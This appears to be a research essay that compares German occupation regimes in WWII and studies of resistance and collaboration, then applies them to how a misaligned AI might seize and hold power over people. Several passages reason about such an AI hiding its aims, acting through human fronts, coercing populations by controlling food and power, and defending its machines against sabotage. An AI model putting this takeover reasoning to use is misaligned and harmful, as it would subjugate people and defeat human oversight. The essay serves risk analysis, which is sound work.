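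*How Much Can a Victor Force the Vanquished to Pay?* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2008) presents its estimates as a lower bound because real markets work less smoothly than those in its model. Other problems bias the estimates upward. French GDP figures leave out the black market, which may have been worth 15–20% of GDP. If so, the 1943 payments took about 47% of output instead of 55.5%. Official prices probably also understate inflation, which would make the total in 1939 francs too large. The estimate of twenty years of sacrifice assumes that France would honour Vichy's debts in full, but inflation after the liberation cut the national debt from 216% of GDP in 1944 to 102% in 1948, so people who had lent to the state bore much of the cost.

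The accounts also record what Germany bought, not how willingly people worked for it. If a foreman let a job take twice as long, the accounts would show only lower output, and output was falling for many other reasons.

Germany's gains across Europe are harder to add up. The economic historian Alan Milward, whose estimate Occhino and colleagues cite, calculated that over the whole war the occupied countries supplied revenue equal to 40% of what Germany raised from its own taxpayers. France supplied 42% of that revenue. Scherner and White estimate that foreign funds covered between a quarter and a third of Germany's war costs. The historian Götz Aly claimed that plunder, including the property of German and Austrian Jews, covered 70%, but Adam Tooze is sceptical of that figure in *Solicitous dictatorship*. Even by the lower estimates, the occupied countries' contributions were essential to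 a long war on two fronts.

### Why industrial societies may be easier to exploit

Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, concludes that a ruthless invader can profit from an industrial society by repressing opposition and compelling people to collaborate. He compares the German occupations of both world wars, the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr in 1923–24, the Japanese empire and Soviet control of eastern Europe. His conclusion is nearly the opposite of a common view in international relations, which holds that conquering a modern country is no longer profitable because an educated and nationalistic population will make it ungovernable.

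Economic development helps an invader because a richer economy produces more beyond what its people need to survive and gives the occupier more ways to coerce them. A machinist in Lille is richer than a peasant with a field and a forest nearby, but easier to control. The machinist lives on wages and ration cards, works in a building that soldiers can surround, and cannot feed his family if the factory closes.

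Liberman estimates that a resentful conquered country is worth about half as much economically as a committed ally. During the Second World War, western Europeans contributed far more per person to the German war economy than Poles, Ukrainians, Russians or Greeks. France supplied about half of what Germany extracted from western Europe, though the Netherlands, Belgium and Norway gave up larger shares of their income. Liberman thinks western Europeans would have gone on collaborating indefinitely if the Allies had not come. He adds that mass opposition defeats an invader's attempts at exploitation when morality, foreign pressure or economic interests restrain the invader from using force.

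In his Times Higher Education review, *Vassals can be good for you* (1996), Alex Danchev objects that Liberman's book defines profit too narrowly. Germany's conquests brought together the coalition that destroyed it, and Danchev thinks a conqueror's profit should be calculated with that loss included. Liberman acknowledges the danger. The objection is strong for states with powerful rivals, and it would apply to an AI that was still seizing power, but people living under a conqueror with no rivals left would have no such coalition to help them.

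Later research complicates the link between a country's development and how much an occupier takes from it. Scherner and White report that France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany, while Denmark delivered only about a tenth of its production. They attribute such differences among the more advanced economies to politics. This is compatible with Liberman's condition, since Germany restrained itself in Denmark for much of the war, but development then shows only how much an occupier could take. Dutch farmers also hid production amounting to 20–25% of agricultural output. Scherner and White regard this as evidence that Nazi control had limits, but not as a serious obstacle to it.

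French GDP, uncorrected for the black market, had fallen by 25% by 1943 and by 47% in 1944. Liberman attributes the fall to shortages of raw materials rather than active or passive resistance, while White emphasises the loss of machinery and workers. Neither attributes much of it to people refusing to cooperate, and the amount Germany collected rose steeply in 1943 even as the economy shrank. This counts against the argument's second premise, that people whose work a ruler needs can limit what the ruler does. French workers may have had that power, but they could have used it only by acting together, and each risked losing their wages.

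### The labour draft

At first Germany mostly left production in the occupied countries. But as German workers went to the front, the government came to believe that foreigners would be more productive in German factories, and it put Fritz Sauckel in charge of drafting labour from across occupied Europe. By 1944 Germany had 7.9 million foreign workers, one-fifth of its labour force.

France had 48,567 civilian workers in Germany in September 1941. By the autumn of 1943 it had 649,000, plus 739,000 prisoners of war, together 3.3% of the French population. The shares for Belgium (3.4%) and the Netherlands (3.0%) were similar. Poland and the Soviet Union supplied many more people, but the French included more of the skilled workers that German industry lacked.

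Speer wanted fewer transfers because he feared that they would drive people to flight and armed resistance, and events in France suggested that he was right. Vichy advertised the compulsory labour service as an opportunity, but the people liable for it correctly saw it as dangerous forced labour. Many young men and women went into hiding instead, and the Resistance grew. Until then the safest course had usually been to keep working and avoid attention, but this was no longer true for a young man who received a summons. That change probably explains their response better than any large rise in patriotism since 1941.

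Each worker who left also shrank the French economy while Germany was demanding more from it. Scherner and White cite an estimate that foreign labour in Germany was worth about 10% of German war spending, well below the quarter to a third that came from foreign funds. Roth (2014), in *Wages of Destruction? A Reappraisal*, counts about 36 million people who had to work for the German war effort in the occupied territories, compared with 13.5 million in the Reich. The 36 million figure depends heavily on what counts as forced work, but it suggests that Germany got much of its labour from people who still lived at home.

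### Plunder in the East

*Occupied Economies*, by Klemann and Kudryashov, describes Germany's choice between plundering the conquered countries and using their economies. According to a Wilson Center notice of the book, Germany emphasised production for its war in western Europe and the Czech lands, which kept those economies functioning. Farther east, racism pushed policy towards plunder, and the Germans took food, materials and people with little concern for whether the economy could recover.

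This probably yielded much less per person. Milward estimates that France supplied 42% of all the revenue from occupied countries, and Liberman estimates that it supplied about half of what western Europe paid. Together, these estimates imply that everything outside western Europe supplied roughly a sixth, although far more people lived there. The calculation is crude because it combines two authors' definitions. It also leaves out grain that soldiers took without paying and the work of people deported to Germany, which were among the main things the East provided. Poorer economies would have yielded less under any policy, so brutality does not explain the whole gap.

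The Wilson Quarterly (2008) quotes the economists' conclusion that France's payments were probably the "maximum degree of exploitation that is feasible when a state is left intact". Getting that much required a population that could keep working. French rations fell from about 2,500 calories a day before the war to as low as 1,200, and mortality rose, but Germany had a practical reason to feed the people whose output it relied on, such as French machinists, enough to keep them alive and working.

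Germany's need for output did not protect the Jews, whom it went on murdering through a severe labour shortage. The need also came too late for a vast number of Soviet prisoners of war, whom the German army left to die in the winter of 1941–42, when it still expected to win quickly. Within months Sauckel was drafting Soviet civilians to work in German factories. The same change in the war saved French industry. Early Nazi policy was to strip France of most of its industry and return it to farming, and Berlin dropped the idea only when the advance into Russia stalled and it needed the factories. An AI that never needed human output, or had stopped needing it, would lack even this reason for restraint.

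## Comparisons of places with and without local cooperation

In October 1942 the German police in France had thirty trains ready to deport Jews but used none, because the French government had stopped its police from making mass arrests. In the same month the German police in the Netherlands seized more than 12,000 Jews, the inmates of labour camps and their families, and sent almost all of them to Auschwitz. Both figures come from EHRI's comparison of the western countries. The willingness of local authorities to help therefore seems to have mattered a great deal. But Germany controlled France just as firmly in October as in July, so a refusal could stop an operation without threatening the occupation.

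### When governments and police stopped helping

Pierre Laval's refusal in September 1942 worked because the Germans needed his help with other things. Karl Oberg and Helmut Knochen, who commanded the SS and the security police in France, needed French policemen to help fight the resistance and French factories to supply the war, so they held back their own anti-Jewish experts. Adolf Eichmann objected from Berlin, but Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, backed Oberg and Knochen.

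The Germans next tried to enlarge the group of people Vichy was willing to hand over. After occupying southern France in November, they pressed the government to revoke the French citizenship of Jewish immigrants who had acquired it, so that they could be deported as foreigners. The talks went on for months while trains were available, and in August 1943 Pétain refused. From then on the Germans acted without Vichy. Alois Brunner, Eichmann's special representative, organised arrests with a team of SS officers and squads that included French fascists, and they no longer spared French citizens.

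The Germans never managed roundups in France on the scale of those in July 1942. They had too few police, Jews in the south had never had to wear the yellow star, and by September 1943 the resistance and Jewish organisations had built large networks for hiding people. About a quarter of the 320,000 Jews in France did not survive the war, compared with up to three-quarters of the 140,000 in the Netherlands. Vichy's refusals to cooperate explain only part of this difference. Hiding networks also grew earlier in France because of the labour draft, and Vichy had made the mass deportations of 1942 possible. Its refusals saved lives but did not weaken German control of France.

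When regular policemen in Amsterdam became reluctant to arrest Jews in the autumn of 1942, Dutch National Socialists took over and the deportations continued. The Germans also made arrests easier by granting temporary exemptions from deportation, which gave people a reason to stay at home. The Jewish Council helped administer these exemptions, which covered as many as 46,000 people in December 1942. The Germans then gradually withdrew most of them, and police arrested the former holders at their registered addresses during the evening curfew. Between early March and late July 1943, the Germans deported more than 34,000 people from the Netherlands to the extermination camp at Sobibor, of whom 18 survived.

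The Dutch constables were easier to replace than the French police partly because nobody could refuse on behalf of all of them. Hanns Rauter had already taken control of the force from the Dutch authorities, so a constable who refused deprived the Germans of only one policeman, whereas Laval could withhold the whole French force at once. An AI that ruled through an intact government would also risk having one leader withhold an entire force. It could avoid this by giving orders to each official separately, but those orders would then lack the authority of a cabinet or a leader like Pétain.

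In Belgium, many Jews stopped complying after German military police carried out violent round-ups in Antwerp and Brussels in August and September 1942, in full view of the public. The remaining Jews took off their stars, sold their furniture and looked for false papers, and by the end of October deportations had fallen for good. About 40% of the 66,000 Jews in Belgium did not survive. The persecutors in the Netherlands used less public violence because they had learned from the strike of February 1941 that it could cause unrest and economic damage.

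The Danish government stopped work in August 1943, but its civil servants stayed, and the Germans ruled through them. In October German police tried to arrest the country's Jews without Danish help. Word of the plan had leaked, and more than 7,000 people escaped by boat to Sweden, while the Germans caught fewer than 500. The following year the Germans arrested the Danish police. They set up the HIPO Corps, an auxiliary police force recruited from Danish collaborators, but did not restore ordinary policing. Danish farmers kept selling food to Germany. The occupation continued without the government or the police, though it became more violent and less able to carry out the policies that required Danish help.

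### The Dutch railway strike of 1944

Railway workers had more direct power over the German army than policemen did. On 17 September 1944, as Allied airborne troops landed near Arnhem, the Dutch government in London called a railway strike by radio to stop the Germans from moving reinforcements. Until then, Dutch crews had kept the trains running, including those that carried Jews out of the country. About 30,000 railway workers stopped work, and many went into hiding.

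The Germans brought in their own railwaymen to run the trains that mattered most to the army, and did not try to restore normal service. They also stopped food shipments to the western Netherlands for several weeks, partly as a reprisal. The Dutch government had expected the strike to be short, but it lasted until the liberation in the spring of 1945 because the Allies had failed to cross the Rhine at Arnhem. About 20,000 people died in that winter's famine. The strike, the German embargo, the fuel shortage and the frozen canals all contributed, and historians disagree about how much each mattered.

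German rule north of the great rivers continued until May 1945. The Dutch railway strike deprived Germany of trained railwaymen and much of the network's capacity when it was short of both, but it harmed the population more than the occupier. A strike like this hurts a ruler quickly only if the ruler needs what the strikers produce. By the autumn of 1944 the Germans needed only a few military rail lines and could let Amsterdam go hungry.

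The Germans also had a reserve of workers that an AI might lack. Germany had some 80 million people and its own railway company, and it could send crews across the border within days. An AI in the dependent phase would have to replace strikers with machines or with people from the same population that was on strike. It would be more vulnerable than the Germans if the strikers had rare skills, such as maintaining the equipment that makes chips. But if it controlled the distribution of food and power, it could use them as Seyss-Inquart used the embargo.

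### Direct rule in Poland and the occupied Soviet Union

Germany never sought the cooperation of a national government in Poland. EHRI describes the German method there as a "terror concept" that included war on the civilian population.

The Germans still used Poles for the lower levels of government. In the autumn of 1939 they ordered pre-war policemen back to duty under threat of severe punishment. More than 10,000 served in what Poles called the Blue Police, after their uniforms. They patrolled, guarded ghettos and searched for Jews in hiding. In the countryside, village heads passed on demands for grain and for workers to send to Germany, and they could lose their property or their lives if the village fell short. These men had no say over policy, but they were useful to the Germans because they knew which farmer owned a second cow and which family had a son of working age.

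The occupied Soviet Union followed the same pattern over a much larger area. German officers appointed mayors and village elders, and a few German gendarmes in a rural district might supervise far more local auxiliary police. Roughly 300,000 men were serving in these auxiliary forces by the end of 1942. Some hated Soviet rule or wanted a share of Jewish property, while others joined to get out of a prisoner-of-war camp or to feed their families. German brutality drove people to the partisans, but it also made recruiting easier, since a ration and an exemption from forced labour mattered a great deal to people the Germans were starving.

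Under direct rule in the East, the Germans therefore removed higher-level local authorities but still relied on local labour at lower levels. No large territory under German occupation was run without either, so there is no example of how that would have worked. Direct rule also left large areas poorly controlled. By 1943 Soviet partisans held much of the Belorussian countryside, while the Germans held the towns and struggled to protect the railways between them. The Germans stayed until the Red Army drove them out in 1944.

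Yugoslavia is the closest case to a population ending German rule itself. Germany defeated the country in eleven days in April 1941 and left a few weak divisions behind. It relied on a satellite state in Croatia and, from August, a collaborating government in Serbia. An uprising that summer drove the Germans out of part of western Serbia, where communist partisans governed the town of Užice for about two months and ran its arms factory. The Germans brought in combat troops, ordered the shooting of a hundred hostages for every German killed, and retook the town at the end of November.

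The partisans moved to Bosnia and grew in number. By late 1943 Germany had more than a dozen divisions in Yugoslavia, partly because of the resistance and partly because Hitler expected an Allied landing in the Balkans. Many of these units were unfit for the main fronts, but keeping so many troops there was still a burden for a country that was losing the war. The partisans freed a good deal of territory themselves, and took Belgrade together with the Red Army in October 1944. Where local cooperation failed over a wide area, Germany could hold towns and mines but not the country around them, and outside armies then helped drive it out.

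### The French demarcation line as a natural experiment

Comparing Poland with France cannot isolate the effect of local self-government, because Germany left local authorities in place where it expected them to obey and where it had some respect for the inhabitants. If France was calmer than Poland, the cause may have been French self-government or the factors that led Germany to permit it.

Ferwerda and Miller (2014), in *Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule*, tried to get round this problem by comparing French villages a few kilometres apart. The armistice of June 1940 divided France along a 1,200 km demarcation line (Maison du Souvenir, *Dividing up the country*). The German military held final authority north and west of the line, though French officials still did most of the work there. The Vichy government had much greater control to the south. Ferwerda and Miller argue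 that the line's exact course was locally arbitrary, so communes (the smallest French municipalities) on either side should have differed mainly in who governed them.

Their method is a regression discontinuity design, which assumes that things such as wealth, politics and terrain change gradually near the demarcation line, while the governing authority changes abruptly at it. An analyst plots each commune's resistance against its distance from the line, fits one curve to the communes on the German side and another to those on the Vichy side, and extends both to the line. If the curves meet, the change of authority made no visible difference to resistance. If there is a gap between them, and nothing else changes abruptly at the line, the analyst attributes the gap to the change of authority.

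The study counts two kinds of event, sabotage and fighting. Fighting covers armed attacks and ambushes against Germans and their collaborators. Chemins de mémoire, a French government history site, describes an example of sabotage in Normandy, far from the area studied, where four communist resisters derailed a train of German soldiers on leave in April 1942 and killed 28 of them. The comparison uses communes in Charente, Cher, Saône-et-Loire and Vienne, four departments that the line crossed. It omits communes that the line ran through, because the records don't show on which side of the line events there took place.

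In Ferwerda and Miller's raw counts, communes within 5 km of the demarcation line averaged about 1.5 acts of sabotage on the German side and 0.5 on the Vichy side. Within 20 km, the averages were 0.8 and 0.4. Ferwerda and Miller conclude that devolving authority to Vichy significantly reduced resistance.

Ferwerda and Miller attribute this to cooptation. Groups given a share of power have more to lose by fighting the occupier than groups left out. In France the political right gained most from Vichy and the left lost most, and Ferwerda and Miller find more violent resistance in regions where the excluded groups dominated. If this is correct, keeping local officials in office provides an occupier with labour and also makes the officials' political allies less likely to resist violently, for example by sabotaging railways.

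The contrast between the zones was weaker than it sounds, because French clerks and policemen worked in both, and German troops were in both after November 1942. The study compares a zone with more French authority to one with less, and that difference shrank over the period it covers.

### The railway objection

Resisters also chose their targets deliberately. *Lines of Demarcation* (Kocher and Monteiro 2016) re-examined the experiment and argued that the jump at the demarcation line reflected where the main railways ran. Double-track railways were the best targets for delaying German troops because they could carry far more military traffic than single-track ones, and they were much more common on the German side.

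According to Monteiro and Kocher, in *Political Violence during the German Occupation of France 1940-44*, the Germans drew the demarcation line between the occupied and Vichy zones partly to keep strategic railways under their direct control. About two-thirds of the national network was in the occupied zone. Bachelier (1996), in *La SNCF sous l'Occupation allemande 1940-1944*, a history of the French state railway company, quotes the armistice clause that obliged the French government to provide the necessary specialised staff and rolling stock for this part of the network. The German interest in railways therefore influenced both where the line ran and where sabotage would do most damage, so the line was not arbitrary in the way that a comparison across it requires.

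To test the objection, Kocher and Monteiro compare like with like. They estimate the effect separately for communes with and without a double-track railway:

effect = E[Y | D = 1, R = r, X ≤ z] − E[Y | D = 0, R = r, X ≤ z]

Here Y is the number of acts of sabotage in a commune, and E is the average. D is 1 on the German side and 0 on the Vichy side. R is 1 if a double-track line crosses the commune and 0 if not, X is the distance to the demarcation line, and z is the largest distance included. Holding R fixed removes the part of the gap that exists only because one side had more railways.

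The table uses the sabotage counts from Ferwerda and Miller's data. The group averages come from Kocher and Monteiro's supplement, and the overall averages and railway shares follow from them.

| | German side, within 5 km | Vichy side, within 5 km | German side, within 20 km | Vichy side, within 20 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communes | 55 | 48 | 372 | 338 |
| Share with a double-track railway | 40% | 19% | 28% | 10% |
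| Sabotage per commune, all | 1.51 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Sabotage per commune, with such a railway | 3.41 | 2.33 | 2.57 | 2.76 |
| Sabotage per commune, without one | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Within 20 km of the demarcation line, the German side had twice as much sabotage as the Vichy side overall, but slightly less when communes with a main railway and communes without one are compared separately. The overall gap exists because communes with a main railway had by far the most sabotage on both sides, and their share was nearly three times as high on the German side. Within 5 km, some gap remains in each group, but it could be due to chance, given how much sabotage varied between communes.

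Kocher and Monteiro also point out that hardly any of the evidence comes from communes right at the line. Of the 119 communes whose centres lay within 2.5 km of it, 106 dropped out because the line cut through them. The design is strongest when it compares places that are almost touching, and these were mostly missing. The two teams' data differ slightly, but no commune is on opposite sides in the two datasets, and the result holds with either. When Kocher and Monteiro repeat Ferwerda and Miller's kind of regression with railways included, 45 of 50 estimates of the zone's effect are not significant even at the lenient 90% level.

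The results for fighting are similar. Communes with a double-track railway had almost three times as many armed attacks as those without one. None of the eight comparisons between the zones is significant at the 5% level once railways are held constant.

Ferwerda and Miller replied in a 2015 working paper, *Rail Lines and Demarcation Lines*. Kocher and Monteiro cite it in their 2016 article and still maintain the objection. The data don't rule out the original claim. Only 31 communes within 5 km had a double-track railway, which is too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Even among the 139 such communes within 20 km, the margin of error is wide enough that direct German control could have raised sabotage by half. In places without a main railway, the 20 km comparison makes a large increase unlikely, but those places had very little sabotage.

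The experiment therefore no longer provides good evidence that local self-government reduced resistance, though it does not show that self-government had no effect. The railway objection also does not refute all of the cooptation argument. Monteiro and Kocher later built a database from about 160,000 file cards that French historians had compiled on the occupation. A preliminary finding is that both resistance and German repression were more intense where the far left and far right were strong. They think this supports the view that the French right used German protection to attack the French left, which then took up arms. On that view, too, who gained and who lost under the occupier affected resistance, regardless of where the demarcation line ran.

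### German zones and a puppet state in northern Italy

In September 1943 Italy surrendered to the Allies, and Germany occupied the north and centre of the country. Most of this territory went to the Italian Social Republic, a fascist state under Mussolini in which Italians ran the administration and Germans directed military operations. In the north-east, Hitler created two operational zones that Germany effectively annexed. *The Political Legacy of Nazi Annexation* (Cannella, Makarin and Pique, 2024) uses the border between these zones and Mussolini's state for another regression discontinuity design.

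A Gauleiter, a regional Nazi leader who answered directly to Hitler, governed each zone. He could overrule Italian judges, and special courts applied the law of the neighbouring German district. The Gauleiters replaced Italians in local administration with trusted Austrians and Germans. They kept Italian policemen but put them under German command, and they drafted local men mostly into the German forces. Direct rule still required local enforcers, even though German-speaking officials were available just over the Alps.

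Germany's need to preserve Italian collaboration and find enough police limited how much Italian territory it could annex. The propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, wanted to annex the entire region of Veneto and the province of Mantua, and Hitler came to favour a border south of Venice. The final border was a compromise. Germany took Udine because the province contained an important mountain pass, and Belluno because leaving it out would have made a gap between the two zones. The border between these provinces and Treviso, Venice and Vicenza followed old provincial boundaries that had little importance of their own.

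This makes the Italian border a better candidate for a natural experiment than the French line. It was never a front line, and places on both sides stayed under German military control until the last days of the war. Cannella and colleagues find that municipalities on either side had similar pre-war voting and similar shares of German and Slavic surnames. They leave out Bolzano and Trento, which had a large German minority.

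The differences are in standard deviations, a unit based on how much municipalities normally vary. In the annexed zone, deportations of political opponents to concentration camps were more than 0.75 standard deviations higher, episodes of Nazi violence were 1.4 higher, and deaths in Nazi attacks, relative to population, were 0.4 higher. The figure for deportations is probably too low, because the records leave out people sent to two camps inside the zones.

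Cannella and colleagues find no effect of annexation on whether a partisan brigade operated in a municipality or on how far away the nearest one was. This fits poorly with the idea that taking power away from local authorities provokes more resistance. But harsher rule could have increased both anger and fear, and their effects on resistance could have cancelled out. The post-war evidence gives some support to this reading, since people who had lived under German administration seem to have resented it for decades. Between 1946 and 1987, the combined vote share of the communists and neo-fascists was up to 4.3 percentage points higher in the formerly annexed municipalities, and in a 1968 survey people there expressed less trust in politics.

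The location of a brigade is also a crude measure of resistance, because it does not show how many men the brigade had or whether they ever attacked anyone. Cannella and colleagues add that they cannot separate the effect of repression from the effects of other things that changed at the border, or tell what a longer annexation, or one of an entire country, would have done.

### An occupier with no need of local people

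Both border studies compare two ways of giving orders to a population, but Germany used local workers, such as French signalmen and Italian policemen, on both sides of each line. Neither study includes a place where the occupier could do without these workers, so neither can show how people behave when their labour has no value to the ruler, or how the ruler then treats them. Broadstreet's *What are we doing in Historical Political Economy?* warns that the demand for clean causal comparisons distorts which cases scholars study. A border suits such a comparison when the places on either side are nearly the same, which rules out a difference as extreme as that between ruling with people and ruling without them.

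Germany also drew on the same army to control both zones. If Vichy's police freed a German regiment from duty in the south, that regiment could guard railways in the north, so cooperation in one zone helped Germany control the other. A comparison across the line cannot measure this effect because it strengthened German control on both sides. Withdrawing cooperation across a whole country would therefore harm an occupier more than the difference between neighbouring villages suggests.

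None of the cases shows that an occupier could have sustained the extra effort indefinitely. German rule in Poland lasted a little over five years, until an outside army ended it. Another decade of partisan war might have worn the Germans down, or they might have killed or deported so many people that no one was left to fight.

The dispute over the French line also bears on what an AI that no longer needed human work might want from people. If Ferwerda and Miller are right about cooptation, such an AI could still have a reason to keep mayors and parliaments in office, because people who share in power are less likely to attack its machines. If resistance depends mainly on where valuable targets are, as Kocher and Monteiro's evidence suggests, keeping officials in office would protect the AI less, and it would do better to guard its equipment or move it out of reach.

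A strike loses its force when the ruler no longer needs the strikers, but anyone who can reach a railway line, a transformer or a water pipe can still sabotage it, whether or not they ever worked there. In occupied France, most communes had no double-track railway and saw almost no sabotage, while a small number of places along the main lines had two or three attacks each. Machines that no longer needed human workers would still depend on similar places and would have to defend them for as long as hostile people lived nearby.

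## Theories of why rulers need cooperators

Around 1550 the French writer Étienne de La Boétie asked why a whole country obeys one man who is no stronger than any of his subjects. In the *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* he answered that a tyrant has only the power his subjects give him, so he will fall without a fight if they stop serving him. La Boétie also saw that they seldom stop, because many of them would lose something if he fell. Five or six men share the tyrant's profits, and they have six hundred under them, who have six thousand under them in turn.

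David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741) that the governed are always stronger than their governors, who therefore depend on opinion. But a sultan, he wrote, could drive his unarmed subjects like animals, against their will, as long as he persuaded his own guards. On this view, a ruler can do without most people's consent if he has that of the few who carry weapons.

Hannah Arendt's *On Violence* (1970) distinguishes power, which people have when they act together, from violence, which relies on tools. She argued that no government had ever rested on violence alone, since even a ruler who governs by torture needs secret police and informers. She thought only robot soldiers could change this, because they might let one man kill anyone he liked by pushing a button.

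The political scientist Gene Sharp turned the same idea into a practical doctrine. *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973) describes what rulers get from other people, including skills, materials, a belief in their authority and the ability to punish, and lists 198 methods of protest and refusal. Sharp argues that even rule by fear depends on cooperation, because someone has to make the arrests. A threatened miner can still refuse to work, and killing him would not produce the coal the ruler wants.

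### How few supporters are enough

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out selectorate theory, which concerns how many supporters a ruler has to keep satisfied. The selectorate, S, is everyone with a say in choosing the ruler. The winning coalition, W, is the part of the selectorate whose support keeps the ruler in office. In a democracy W is a large share of the voters, while in a military dictatorship it may be a few dozen officers.

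In a simplified version, a ruler divides a sum R equally among the coalition, so each member receives R/W. A member who helps a challenger to power cannot be sure of a place in the new coalition. If the challenger picks supporters at random from the selectorate, the defector's chance is W/S, and the expected reward is

(W/S) × (R/W) = R/S

If a ruler has $100 million to distribute among a coalition of 1,000, drawn from a selectorate of one million, a loyal member gets $100,000 and a defector can expect $100 on average. Members of a small coalition drawn from a large pool therefore tend to stay loyal. A ruler with a small coalition also has reason to spend on private rewards for its members instead of on roads and schools for everyone.

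The evidence for the theory is weaker than its logic. Nobody can observe W directly, so the original tests inferred it from the type of regime. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone reanalysed those tests in 2008 and found that most of the results disappeared when they controlled properly for democracy. Still, the theory describes La Boétie's chain of dependants well. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on how much a human veto hinders an AI's plans, names it as the formal theory closest to its own argument.

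### Rule without consent

In 1789 the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, had about half a million enslaved people and some 30,000 white inhabitants. Planters had kept the enslaved at work for about a century through extreme violence rather than consent. Free people of colour served in the militias and patrols that helped the planters. When the great revolt began in August 1791, the whites and the free people of colour were already in conflict over political rights.

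Saint-Domingue supports Hume better than Sharp. The planters grew rich from the labour of people who had not consented to their rule, but they needed enforcers, and they lost control when the free population split. The Germans likewise ruled occupied Poland by terror but still used Polish policemen and village heads. In Liberman's occupation cases, wages and force kept resentful workers productive, which also suggests that an occupier can profit from people who want it gone.

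If obeying at gunpoint counts as cooperation, Sharp could reply that the enslaved and the Poles cooperated by working. But the claim that all rule rests on cooperation would then be true of almost any ruler and predict very little. Whether people can bear the consequences of stopping, and whether stopping harms the ruler, matter more in practice. The peace researcher Johan Galtung, in *Nonviolence and Israel/Palestine* (1989), pointed out that refusal is much less effective when the ruler wants people gone rather than working.

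A ruler therefore needs some enforcers to help willingly, and needs the people whose work it uses to obey, if only out of fear. Machines could reduce both needs, though not necessarily at the same time.

### Machines in place of supporters

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies this to dictators. They need a coalition to administer the state and prevent uprisings, and the coalition's members can abandon or overthrow them. If AI systems obedient to the dictator performed the state's key functions, the dictator would no longer need the coalition.

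Forethought describes how a small group could reach that position. A head of state might insist that military robots obey him personally. The head of an AI company might build systems that are secretly loyal to him and pass that loyalty on to their successors. Or a few officials might keep the best systems for planning and hacking to themselves. The group would not have to fully automate the army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene. Afterwards the new ruler could replace even his human allies.

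Forethought's study is about human usurpers and assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in the relevant fields. Its central mechanism also applies to a misaligned AI, since a robot that can replace a soldier for a general can also replace one for an AI. The concept of secret loyalty applies too, because an AI that serves its own hidden aims while appearing to serve its employer is in the same position as one that secretly serves an executive.

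The people Forethought considers most likely to attempt a coup already hold high office, so others are used to taking their orders. An AI has no such authority unless it acts through someone who has it. Soldiers who would stay in barracks while one president replaced another might fight if they knew that an AI was taking over. In that case, a misaligned AI would need either a human front or more force than a human plotter would. Forethought mentions one way it could get a front. A usurper might rely on AI systems that only pretend to be loyal, and his coup could succeed for a time before they took power from him. His human followers would have cooperated with the AI without knowing it.

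*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that rulers could stop depending on people without anyone plotting it. Citizens influence a state openly by voting, and less visibly because it needs their taxes, labour and willingness to serve. Even basic functions such as tax collection work mainly because most people comply without constant coercion. If a government antagonises its police and soldiers too much, or the population they come from, its forces may refuse orders or let others overthrow it. As AI takes over more of the economy and the security forces, these pressures weaken. States would have reasons to automate, because rival states are doing it and because AI officials would be cheaper and less likely to build a power base of their own.

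A misaligned AI could benefit from this process without having caused it. If ministries and police forces already ran on AI when it tried to take power, far fewer people could refuse to cooperate. This would shorten or remove the phase in which it depends on humans, at least as administrators and enforcers.

Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states, which live mainly on oil or other resource income, as evidence that governments respond less to citizens whose taxes they do not need. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, extends the comparison to states that would tax AI companies instead of workers. The paper claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty", which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Gulf governments have spent heavily on public jobs and subsidies, partly to keep the population quiet. Norway was a democracy before it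 found oil and has remained one. Rentier states are evidence that governments can become less accountable when they do not need their citizens' taxes. But these governments still need human soldiers and officials, so they are not evidence of what happens when rulers need neither taxes nor human staff.

It is also unclear how much of people's good treatment comes from their usefulness. According to *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a follow-up to the original argument, usefulness explains most of it. Pensioners seem to be a counterexample, since few of them work and rich democracies still spend a great deal on them. But pensioners vote, and younger people enforce election results and expect to grow old themselves. Pensions show that a group can do well without working in a society that still depends on people, though they are weaker evidence about how people would fare in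 a society that no longer depends on them.

### Replies to the argument

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that it is hard to see how the leaders of states and top AI companies could lose power unless AI is misaligned. Ordinary citizens might lose influence, but only to these leaders. This is limited reassurance about an AI takeover, because the AI in that case is misaligned by definition.

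*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. AI agents have no emotions or ethics to hold them to a regime, and courts cannot jail them, so they would not be loyal in the human sense. Automation would also create many redundant and disaffected citizens. The loyalty problem is a good reason for a dictator to hesitate, but it does not make an AI takeover less likely, because it describes how he might lose power to his machines. An AI ruler could face a similar problem if its copies or successors developed different goals. Redundant citizens would have more reason to rebel, but they could no longer do so by going on strike.

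Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios treat technology as the main actor and leave out organised opposition. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that speeds up the loss of influence but none that slows it down. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. For example, depositors who fear that a bank will fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. The expectation of very powerful AI could therefore cause a social upheaval before the AI exists, which Jedlička calls a social singularity.

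This is a serious objection to any forecast in which people watch their power disappear and do nothing. But Jedlička uses historical analogies mainly as illustrations, so he shows that opposition could change the outcome, not how likely it is to do so. Opposition also depends on what people believe is happening. During the concealed phase, they might mobilise against automation in general, but they could not oppose a plot they did not know about.

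### A bargain between people and an AI

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses a bargaining model to work out when an AI that cares nothing for people would still leave them better off than they were before AI. People get a share x of all resources and the AI gets the rest. The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its full productivity that it keeps without human help, ranging from 0 if it can do nothing alone to 1 if it needs no help.

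Without people the AI has all the resources but only a fraction θ of its productivity. With their help it has full productivity and a share 1 − x, so it gains from the partnership only if x is less than 1 − θ. People gain only if x exceeds x_h, the share that makes them as well off as before AI. They must also get at least x̄, the share that keeps human labour and institutions going. Both sides can therefore gain only if

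θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

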